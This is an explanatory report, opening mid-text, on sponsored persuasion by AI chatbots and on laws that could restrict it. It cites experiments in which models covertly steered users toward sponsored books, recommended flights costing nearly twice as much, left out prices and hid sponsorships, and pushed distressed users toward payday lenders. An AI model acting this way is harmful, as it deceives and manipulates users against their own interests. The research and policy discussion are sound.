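- **Persuasion with a label.** The researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored".
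- **Hidden persuasion.** The researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. After choosing, participants could keep the book or swap it for a dollar. The researchers asked whether the service had favoured any books and, if so, which. They then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again.

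For each person, the detection score in the table is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no favouritism. The last column shows how the share of people keeping their book changed, in percentage points, once they knew the truth.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in people keeping their book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
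| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| Persuasion with a label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. People who saw the sponsored books in search results picked them only slightly more often, and the difference between search and chat placement could easily be due to chance. Moving a sponsored product from a search page into a chat therefore did little by itself, and nearly all of the effect came from what the chatbot said about the books.

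This is fairly good news about adverts kept separate from a chatbot's answers, though the experiment didn't test them directly. Sponsored books came first among the chatbot's own recommendations, whereas ChatGPT's adverts appear below its answer and link to another site, so they may well have less effect on an immediate choice. But a single shopping session can't show the effect of seeing the same brand under ChatGPT's answers every day for a year.

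The persuasive effect was much larger than any that researchers have found for television advertising, where doubling a typical brand's adverts raises its sales by about 1 per cent. But persuasion was easy in this experiment because the books were free, few participants can have had a firm favourite in mind, and nobody else was trying to sell them anything. It would be harder for a chatbot to persuade someone to switch from a coffee brand she has bought for ten years.

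The chatbot that tried to hide its persuasion swayed far fewer people than the one that didn't, but its users still chose the imaginary sponsor's books about twice as often as chance would predict. Only 15 per cent of them reported any favouritism. In the ordinary persuasion group, 22 per cent did, and about four fifths of the books they named were sponsored. People mostly failed to spot the favouritism because they didn't suspect the chatbot, not because they suspected it and guessed the wrong books.

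### Why labels did so little

The label and warning together reduced the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. This change was not statistically significant, but given the margin of error, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. Even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half the participants choosing a sponsored book.

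Labels may work poorly in a chat because they show who paid without countering the chatbot's argument. Suppose a reader tells a chatbot that she likes slow mysteries set in cold places, and it recommends a sponsored novel about a murder in Iceland. She learns from the label that the publisher paid, but the book suits her just as well, and she can't tell which better book the chatbot might otherwise have named.

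Users may not see a sponsorship label as a sign of bias. Even in the labelled group, the average detection score was only 35 per cent. Salvi and colleagues suggest that some participants saw which books were sponsored but did not connect this with the chatbot's behaviour.

Other people miss the label itself. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that guessed each user's interests and personality from the conversation, then put a recommendation for one of ten products linked to the topic into its answers. They gave 179 people a version with no adverts, unlabelled adverts, or adverts disclosed by a label at the bottom right of the screen. About half of the people shown the label still didn't notice any adverts. Very few clicked on it, and several asked the chatbot about the adverts instead.

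Participants rated answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than answers without adverts. When a notice disclosed the adverts, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. When they learned about the unlabelled adverts, participants described the practice as deceptive and manipulative.

Both experiments suggest that labels can change how people feel about a chatbot without protecting them much. A company that discloses its adverts may lose some trust, while one that hides them may get better ratings until users find out. However, Tang and colleagues did not measure purchases, and users could easily miss a label in the corner of the screen. A chatbot that said in its answer, "The bakery pays us to recommend it" might protect users better than either label.

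In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations, inserted the same advert before, within or after the answer, and asked people which version they preferred. People tended to dislike the positions that made adverts easiest to see. When the adverts were labelled "Sponsored", preferences shifted towards the end of the answer, which is where ChatGPT and Copilot put them. The placement users prefer is therefore likely to work less well for advertisers, who want their adverts to be noticed.

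### Were the persuaded readers worse off?

In the book experiment, between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept their book instead of taking the dollar, with no significant difference between the groups. The chatbot had apparently convinced people they wanted the sponsored books rather than just worn them down. If they valued their books as much as everyone else did, it is unclear what harm the persuasion caused.

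The experiment left out the most obvious harm, which is that advertising can steer people toward worse deals. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the others. In a real market, a sponsor may pay for promotion because its product is more expensive or because few people would choose it otherwise. People persuaded to take a bad loan could also lose far more money than people persuaded to buy a random book.

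The dollar offer is also a crude measure. Suppose the chatbot steers a woman to a book worth $2 to her when she would otherwise have found one worth $4. She would turn down the dollar for either book, so the test records no loss, although she is $2 worse off. She also has to decide before reading the book, when her opinion of it still comes largely from the chatbot.

The second offer of a dollar comes close to Arrington's proposed test for advertising, which is whether people stand by a desire once they reflect on it. About one in seven of those who had kept their book after being persuaded gave it up when they learned the truth. That understates how many minded, since roughly four in ten people in the persuasion group had chosen unsponsored books and had no reason to change their minds. Still, most people who wanted their book went on wanting it. Arrington would take this as a sign that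 the choice was their own, while Crisp could say so only of the second choice, made after they learned the truth.

Competitors have a clearer complaint, because unsponsored books won 78 per cent of choices with search placement but only 39 per cent when the chatbot argued against them. They lost half their readers for reasons unrelated to the books. If this happened in a real shop, every publisher would need to pay for promotion just to keep its sales, and new authors who could not afford it would be hard to find. Reader satisfaction is therefore not enough to show that the market is working well.

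### When the sponsored choice costs twice as much

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would recommend something plainly worse for the user. In each test, one of 23 models acted as a travel assistant and could recommend a cheap flight or a similar, sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Hidden instructions encouraged the assistant to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it to.

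Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of tests, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 per cent. On average, models recommended it to 64 per cent of users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor. Some models may have assumed that richer people care less about price, but paying double for a similar flight is a bad deal at any income.

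The researchers looked at other ways a chatbot could put its sponsor first. When a user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, every model at least sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 always did. Models rarely lied about the flights, but some left out prices that would have made the sponsor look bad. Many did not mention the sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the least likely to recommend the more expensive flight, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 per cent of the time.

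In one test, the sponsor was a lender whose loans would probably harm the user. GPT-5.1 recommended it 71 per cent of the time.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these tests on ten downloadable models and two older ones from OpenAI. The downloadable models recommended the more expensive flight 47 per cent of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53 per cent. When the user also made a short request for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, the rate fell to 1 per cent for the downloadable models and zero for the OpenAI models.

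This is the most encouraging result in these studies because it suggests that users can protect themselves with a short request for a table. When a table lists a $600 flight next to a $1,300 one, the more expensive flight is hard to recommend. But users have to know to ask, and most people in the book experiment suspected nothing. A table also works best for things that differ mainly in price. It would help much less with choosing novels or deciding whether to buy anything at all.

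The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to someone in financial distress in all 200 tests, and the downloadable models did so in 96 per cent of theirs. These figures come from searching the answers for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so they could include a few warnings against borrowing. Maier and colleagues checked 30 answers by hand and thought such mistakes were rare. They don't expect comparison tables to stop chatbots from steering desperate people to payday lenders, since every option in the table could be a payday lender.

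The replication also shows that these rates depend heavily on details of the test. In the first attempt, the model grading the answers kept running out of space before giving a verdict, and the rate of sponsored recommendations was measured at under 5 per cent. After the researchers fixed this and two other faults, their results broadly agreed with the original, except for GPT-4o. It recommended the sponsored flight 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 71 per cent implied by the earlier study, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in between.

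Neither set of flight tests included customers, so the tests show that many models will recommend a bad deal, but not that people will accept one when they can see the price. The book experiment shows that people follow a chatbot's advice, but only when they choose between products of similar quality. To measure how much money a sponsored chatbot could cost people, researchers would need to combine the two designs and let real customers choose between products at different prices.

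### From prompted models to products on sale

In all of these experiments, the researchers instructed the model to favour sponsors or to insert adverts. OpenAI says it does not do this in ChatGPT, and its rules would keep adverts out of a conversation about serious financial hardship. The results show what a company could do with a few lines of text, but they are not evidence that any company is doing it.

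Outsiders can't easily confirm this, because they can't see a company's full instructions to its model or how the company trained it. They could ask ChatGPT for recommendations in many product categories and check whether a brand appears more often after it starts advertising. This would catch a large effect, but the brand might also appear more often for other reasons, such as increased press coverage around the campaign's launch.

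In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, a product that is closer to the experiments. *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes how a user who clicks on an advert can start a conversation with a chatbot that the business sponsors. The nearest comparison is the group that saw labels and a warning, in which 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book. But those people were using what seemed to be a general shopping assistant, while someone who clicks on a bakery's advert knows that she is about to talk to the bakery's chatbot, and may be as sceptical as she would be with a shop assistant. Users can also avoid the sales pitch by staying in the main conversation.

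Chatbot companies face commercial pressure to go further. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, estimates that a click on a ChatGPT advert would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return from Google, but one advertiser paid $1.72. If other advertisers have the same experience, they will pay less or ask for something more effective. The book experiment suggests what they might gain. When the chatbot argued for sponsored books, shoppers made 344 more sponsored choices per thousand shoppers than when it only placed those books first. With a label and a warning, the increase was still 287. A company could therefore disclose that an answer contains promotion and keep most of the promotion's value to sponsors.

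Qiu and Mei describe computer scientists' proposals for auctions in which advertisers bid to influence a chatbot's answer word by word, or pay to shape a summary. As of May 2026, they knew of no company that had publicly disclosed such a system. They also warn that a chatbot could influence users without naming a product. For example, it might describe home baking as tedious, which would help every bakery that sells bread. No particular sentence could be labeled as an ad, and users would have nothing to compare the answer with.

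The flight and book studies came out in April and May 2026, and models released since then might behave differently. The newest models in the replication, two versions of Qwen from February and April 2026, recommended the more expensive flight 81 and 73 per cent of the time, so recent models are not reliably better. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites a later paper by Wadi and Ma on whether sponsorship biases the choices of AI agents.

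More capable models could be better at persuading people, or better at refusing to work against them. Existing results suggest that whether a model refuses depends heavily on its developer. Researchers who told five models to persuade found no significant differences in how well the models did it. Models that were only nudged towards a sponsor favoured it at rates from 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Developers can evidently train a model to resist a sponsor's hint, but they also write the model's instructions, and sponsors would be paying them.

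## How could a law against advertising in AI systems be written?

A law could ban sponsors from paying for such instructions, but a paid recommendation can read exactly like an unpaid one. The most detailed attempt to deal with this is the Youth AI Privacy Act, a US Senate bill that would stop chatbot companies from advertising to users they know are under 18. California and Utah have passed narrower rules. The EU bans targeting adverts with sensitive data, but that ban may not apply to ChatGPT. The Senate bill would cover cases such as a bakery paying a chatbot company to mention it. It deals less well with commissions, sponsored recommendations that a model learns in training, and adverts aimed at AI agents.

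### What the Senate bill would ban

Senator Ed Markey introduced the bill, S. 4199, in March 2026, and the Senate Commerce Committee passed it unanimously on 5 August, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). The text he offered the committee, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act*, applies both to developers, who build or modify the underlying model, and to deployers, who offer the chatbot to the public. If they know a user is a minor, they may not configure a chatbot to:

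1. advertise to that user, or
2. recommend a product or service to that user if the recommendation's "weight or credibility" is "materially affected by a financial connection" between the developer or deployer and the seller.

The first rule would cover the adverts that ChatGPT shows below its answers. OpenAI already withholds these from accounts it believes belong to minors, so the rule would turn a company policy into a legal duty. But the bill does not define "advertise". OpenAI chooses adverts with a system separate from the model that writes the answers, so a company might argue that its chatbot is not advertising. The argument would probably fail, because the bill defines a chatbot as an interface, and the advert appears in that interface.

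The second rule covers promotion within the answer, but lawyers could read it in two ways. Almost the same phrase appears in the Federal Trade Commission's guidance on endorsements, where an influencer must disclose a payment if the audience would trust the endorsement less knowing about it. If the rule is read the same way, a company paid by a bakery could not have its chatbot recommend the bakery's bread to a minor, even if the chatbot would have picked it anyway.

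But the guidance covers connections that *might* affect an endorsement's credibility, and the bill covers only those that actually do. A company could argue that the Commission has to prove the money changed the recommendation. Investigators would then have to work out what the chatbot would have said without the deal, which is much harder than finding the contract. Congress could avoid this dispute by using "might" in the bill too.

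### Knowing that a user is a minor

Under the bill, a company counts as knowing that a user is a minor if it actually knows, or if the knowledge is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". If a girl asked a chatbot for help with her ninth-grade homework and mentioned her fifteenth birthday, the Commission would consider all the evidence, including whether a reasonable person would have realised her age.

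The bill does not require companies to verify ages or collect any new information about age. This gives companies some reason to avoid finding out how old their users are. OpenAI estimates its users' ages, so it would have trouble denying what its estimates showed, while a company that made no estimates would leave less evidence.

In *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, Daly (2026) makes the opposite objection on behalf of the digital rights group EFF. Daly expects the bill to make companies collect more data because it protects only some users. The bill's disclaimer only partly answers this objection, since no company would have to check ages, but one that risked a penalty for every fifteen-year-old it missed might check anyway. A law protecting users of every age would remove the problem, but it would cost companies far more revenue and would probably fail in an American court.

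### Enforcement and prospects

The Commission could enforce the bill as it enforces its own rules against unfair or deceptive practices. A state's attorney general could also sue for damages or a court order on behalf of residents, unless the Commission was already suing the same company over the same violation. Markey's text let parents sue as well, but the committee removed this right, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that still supports the bill. Without parents' lawsuits, enforcement would depend on whether officials had the time and were willing to act.

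The bill is still a long way from becoming law. FastDemocracy's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) lists no action after the committee's vote in August. Both the Senate and the House must pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, or its supporters will have to introduce it again. Its wording may also have changed, since the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* reports that the committee adopted four other amendments along with Markey's text.

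The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed this bill and several others. Casper (2026) reports in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* that the association called the bills' standards vague and thought parents should keep the main responsibility for what children do online. The complaint about vagueness is fair for the second rule. Relying on parents makes less sense for promotion within the answer, because a parent who read the answer could not tell that anyone had paid for it.

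### What the states have done

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) reports that state legislatures considered nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026. Few cover advertising in much detail. The table compares the Senate bill with three state measures.

| | Whom it protects | Labelled adverts | Paid recommendations | Using the chat to choose adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S. 4199** (proposed) | Known minors | Banned | Banned if money materially affects them | No adverts to choose |
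| **Utah HB 452** | Users of mental health chatbots | Allowed | Allowed if disclosed | Banned |
| **California SB 1119** | Children using companion chatbots | Allowed if suitable for their age | Unclear when the child asks for one | Allowed for product interests mentioned in the same session |
| **New York S 9051B** | Minors using AI companions | No rule | No direct rule | No direct rule |

Utah's law is the oldest of the three. It lets a mental health chatbot promote a product during a conversation if the chatbot identifies the advert and discloses the sponsor, but the company may not use what someone types to choose the advert. If a man tells the chatbot he can't sleep, the company can't use that to show him a mattress advert, though he could still see a labelled one by coincidence. The law removes much of the commercial value of what users confide, but it still lets sponsors pay for what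 the chatbot itself says.

California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and its advertising rules take effect in July 2027 (CalMatters, 2026). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company may not use personal information from the chat to target adverts at a child, but it may use the child's age, rough location and device, and any interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session. If a boy says he wants new trainers, the company may show him a labelled advert for trainers, but it may not add this interest to a profile of him.

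The July version of the bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), was stricter than the final law. It required companies to stop chatbots from "facilitating product advertisements during chats". The final law requires them to stop only adverts that break its other rules, and it exempts recommendations that a user explicitly asks for, which are the most valuable to a sponsor. If a child asks which trainers to buy and the chatbot names a brand that has paid, the company might still have to label the answer as an advert, but this is uncertain because the law does not define "advertising".

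California's law addresses age more directly than the Senate bill. A company must either use the age information supplied by a phone's operating system or app store, or give every user the protections meant for children. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue, but a financial loss must exceed $1,000 per child, so one small purchase would not qualify. The law covers only "companion" chatbots, those able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and a company selling a general assistant might dispute that its product is one.

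New York's legislature has passed a bill that would ban certain chatbot features for minors rather than regulate adverts. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these include flattery, emotional appeals, and statements framed as the AI's personal opinions. The bill would stop a chatbot from telling a fourteen-year-old that it personally loves a bakery's cinnamon buns, whether or not the bakery had paid, but it would not stop the bakery from paying for a recommendation.

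### The gap in European law

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Constantin reports that ChatGPT had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. From January 2027 OpenAI must publish an archive of the past year's adverts, showing who paid for each one, when it ran, how OpenAI targeted it and how many people it reached.

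But the Act's ban on targeting adverts with sensitive data applies to online platforms, and ChatGPT is designated as a search engine. The Act's requirement to label adverts and its ban on profile-based adverts for minors also apply to platforms. Constantin writes that the Commission chose the search engine category so that OpenAI could not claim a platform's protection from liability for ChatGPT's own output. The resulting gap in the advertising rules seems to be an accident.

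Someone in Europe who tells ChatGPT about her diabetes still has some protection, because the GDPR normally requires a company to get explicit consent before using health data for advertising. The Digital Services Act's ban, by contrast, applies even to people who consent, and the dispute over Meta's consent screens shows how much a company can influence whether people do. The Act also requires the largest search engines to assess the risks their services create, which gives the Commission some leverage.

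The EU could close the gap by adding search engines to the articles that name platforms. OpenAI uses software to classify conversations as emotionally vulnerable so that it can keep adverts out of them, and this may itself involve sensitive data. A ban should therefore let companies use such data to withhold an advert from someone but not to select one.

The archive will help researchers study adverts that appear below an answer, since each has a fixed headline and picture. It would be less useful for promotion within answers. If ChatGPT wrote a different recommendation for every user, a single campaign could produce a million versions, and a list of advertisers would not show how strongly the chatbot had recommended their products.

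### Commissions, data deals and a company's own products

A clear case of paid promotion involves a sponsor, a contract and a payment for favourable words. Many commercial arrangements lack at least one of these.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which mixer to buy. Two shops sell similar ones for £200. One pays the chatbot company a 5 per cent commission, or £10, if she buys through its link, and the other pays nothing. The company therefore has a financial connection with the first shop. If the customer were a minor, the Senate bill's second rule would apply only if that connection materially affected the recommendation. The company might reply that its model has no information about commissions. Even if this is true, the company earns more when the chatbot suggests buying a mixer than when it suggests using a whisk.

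A regulator could follow the links and look for the codes that identify who earns the commission. The company's payment records would be better evidence, because links often pass through a redirect that hides where they lead. If the model receives information about commissions, the regulator could have the company run the same questions without that information and see whether the recommendations change.

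Data partnerships are harder to regulate because the AI company may be the one paying. Suppose a recipe site would normally charge a chatbot company £1 million to use its archive, but agrees to take £600,000 if the chatbot recommends its cookbooks. The site has in effect spent £400,000 on promotion, although it has only received money. A ban on accepting payments from sponsors would miss this deal, but the Senate bill's broader term, "financial connection", would cover it. To detect it, a regulator would have to check the contract for promises about prominence and compare the price with that of similar archives.

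A developer's own products raise a different problem. If Google's chatbot recommends a Google phone, the deployer and the seller are the same company, and a company probably cannot have a financial connection with itself. The connection would be easier to establish if a subsidiary sold the phone, so the result could depend on the company's legal structure. The bill's first rule might cover both cases, depending on what "advertise" means.

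A ban on paid advertising would allow a company's chatbot to recommend the company's own phone, just as it allows a bakery to hang a sign over its door, even though ownership is easy to discover and a regulator could compare how often rival chatbots recommend the same phone.

### Sponsorship learned in training

A developer could build sponsorship into a chatbot through its training instead of its instructions. For example, the developer could take money from a bakery chain and train its model on thousands of conversations that praise the chain. The model would then tend to recommend the chain, and an investigator would find no advert, link or hidden instruction.

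Markey's text mentions this danger in its opening findings, but its rules may not cover it. They forbid a company that knows a user is a minor to "configure or modify" a chatbot in certain ways. A developer usually trains a model before anyone uses it, so the developer could say it knew of no minor at the time. Congress could fix this by also forbidding companies to provide such a chatbot to a user they know is a minor.

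A regulator could look for sponsorship of this kind by comparing versions of a model. Suppose the old version names the chain in 100 of 1,000 conversations about where to buy bread, and the new version names it in 180. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 30. But the chain may have opened new branches or had good reviews, so the test can detect a change without showing that anyone paid for it.

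Investigators would then need training records, contracts, or an employee willing to talk, so the Senate bill's protection for whistleblowers may matter more here than any technical test. Neither method would help if the chain had filled the internet with flattering articles for developers to collect. In that case the developer has no financial connection with the chain and may not know that its model has learned to favour the chain.

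### Adverts aimed at AI agents

An AI agent that shops for someone may consult outside services, such as a price-comparison tool, and these can return paid results. The person sees only what the agent passes on. *Ads for Agents* measured how common such adverts were among services that use the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools, in November 2026. Of the 101,363 services that anyone could reach without logging in, 579 (about 0.6 per cent) showed evidence of adverts. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers could not test services that require a login.

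The market is small, but its adverts are poorly labelled. Only 9.3 per cent of the 6,499 adverts carried an explicit sponsored label, and about 65 per cent of their links had hidden destinations. When the researchers changed a question about a subject into a request to buy something, the tools returned substantially different adverts, but no tool disclosed more than before.

The Senate bill would probably not cover most of this. If a shop pays the operator of a comparison tool, the chatbot's developer and deployer receive nothing, so neither has a financial connection with the shop. They have not necessarily configured the chatbot to advertise either. A regulator could find many of these adverts as the researchers did, by sending tools harmless test questions and examining the results. It could not rely on the lists that ordinary advert blockers use, because the main one recognised only 4.5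 per cent of the links.

The researchers propose attaching a standard note to each paid result that identifies the advertiser, the commercial relationship, why the result was selected and where the link really leads. The chatbot's interface could then show this note to the user regardless of what the model wrote. For this to work, a law would have to require tool operators to supply the note and chatbot companies to display it. On about half of the services that returned adverts, the operators had inserted the adverts themselves, so a rule that applied only to advertising networks would miss many adverts.

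### Wording that would cover more cases

A broader clause might read: "A provider of an AI system may not accept anything of value in return for the system favouring a product or service, whether through its training, its instructions or the tools it uses." The words "anything of value" would include the recipe site's discount. Because the clause mentions training, it would remove the argument about when the developer knew its users. A regulator would not have to prove that the bargain had changed a particular answer, because the clause forbids the bargain.

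Commissions need a second clause, because a shop may offer everyone the same 5 per cent without asking for favourable treatment. It could require a company to keep information about what it earns from each product away from the people and systems that shape its recommendations. Auditors can check compliance with this rule more easily than they can judge a million answers. OpenAI says it already maintains this separation for ChatGPT's adverts, and the clause would make it a general duty, though companies would still have an incentive to recommend buying something.

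Neither clause covers political causes. Adding them would bring in speech that American courts protect much more strongly. Lin has proposed a narrower approach: treating paid distribution of a chatbot as election advertising. If a party built a chatbot that argues for its candidate and paid a social network to show it to voters, election officials could apply the rules on naming sponsors to that payment without classifying every sentence the chatbot wrote. The proposal would not affect a chatbot on the party's own website, or an unpaid developer whose model favours one side. It could also lead platforms to refuse all political chatbots, as Google and Meta did with political adverts in the EU.

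### Comparing the alternatives

A legislature can restrict advertising in AI systems without banning it completely. The table lists six options, several of which could be combined.

| Option | What it prevents | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Secret sponsorship | Little | Persuasion that works despite the label |
| **Separated adverts only** | Paid promotion within answers | Income that companies might earn from it | Targeted adverts, and promotion of the company's own products |
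| **Duty of loyalty to the user** | Advice that serves the company at the user's expense | Legal disputes about what good advice is | Adverts shown apart from the advice |
| **Tax on advertising** | Adverts that are barely worth buying | Less money for free services | Adverts profitable enough to bear the tax |
| **Ban for minors** | Adverts to users known to be under 18 | Pressure to check everyone's age | Adverts to adults, and to minors who pass as adults |
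| **Ban for everyone** | Nearly all paid promotion by chatbots | Free access that adverts pay for, and a way for new firms to find customers | Companies' own products, and adverts elsewhere |

Disclosure is the cheapest option and the easiest to defend in court, but it had little effect in the book experiment. A rule allowing only adverts that are separate from answers would ban the form of promotion that worked best in that experiment. It would cost the industry little today, because no large company says that it sells promotion within answers. Legislators may find such a rule easier to pass now than after companies depend on income from such promotion.

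A duty of loyalty would require a chatbot company to put the user's interests first when giving advice, as the law already requires of trustees and some financial advisers. It is the only option in the table that clearly covers a company's own products. It would forbid recommending a sponsored flight at twice the price of a similar one, but it would be much harder to apply to a choice between two good loaves of sourdough. A company that feared lawsuits might also stop its chatbot from making specific recommendations. A legislature could reduce this risk by judging how a company produces its advice instead of whether each recommendation was the best available.

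A tax could discourage promotion within answers more than separate adverts. Suppose a company earns $1 from a separate advert and could earn $3 from promotion within the answer. A 70 per cent tax on promotion within answers would leave it with 90 cents, so it would do better to sell the separate advert. The tax authority would still have to detect promotion within answers, and a company willing to hide it from a regulator could hide it from a tax inspector too. A tax on all chatbot adverts would be easier to collect, since companies already have to record their advertising revenue, but it would give them no reason to prefer the less manipulative kind.

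The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, opposes blanket bans on targeted advertising, arguing that they would take money from free services and that lawmakers should address specific harms instead. This is a strong objection to banning all adverts in chatbots, since OpenAI would have to replace its advertising income or offer less to people who don't pay. It is much weaker against a ban on promotion within answers, which would not affect that income.
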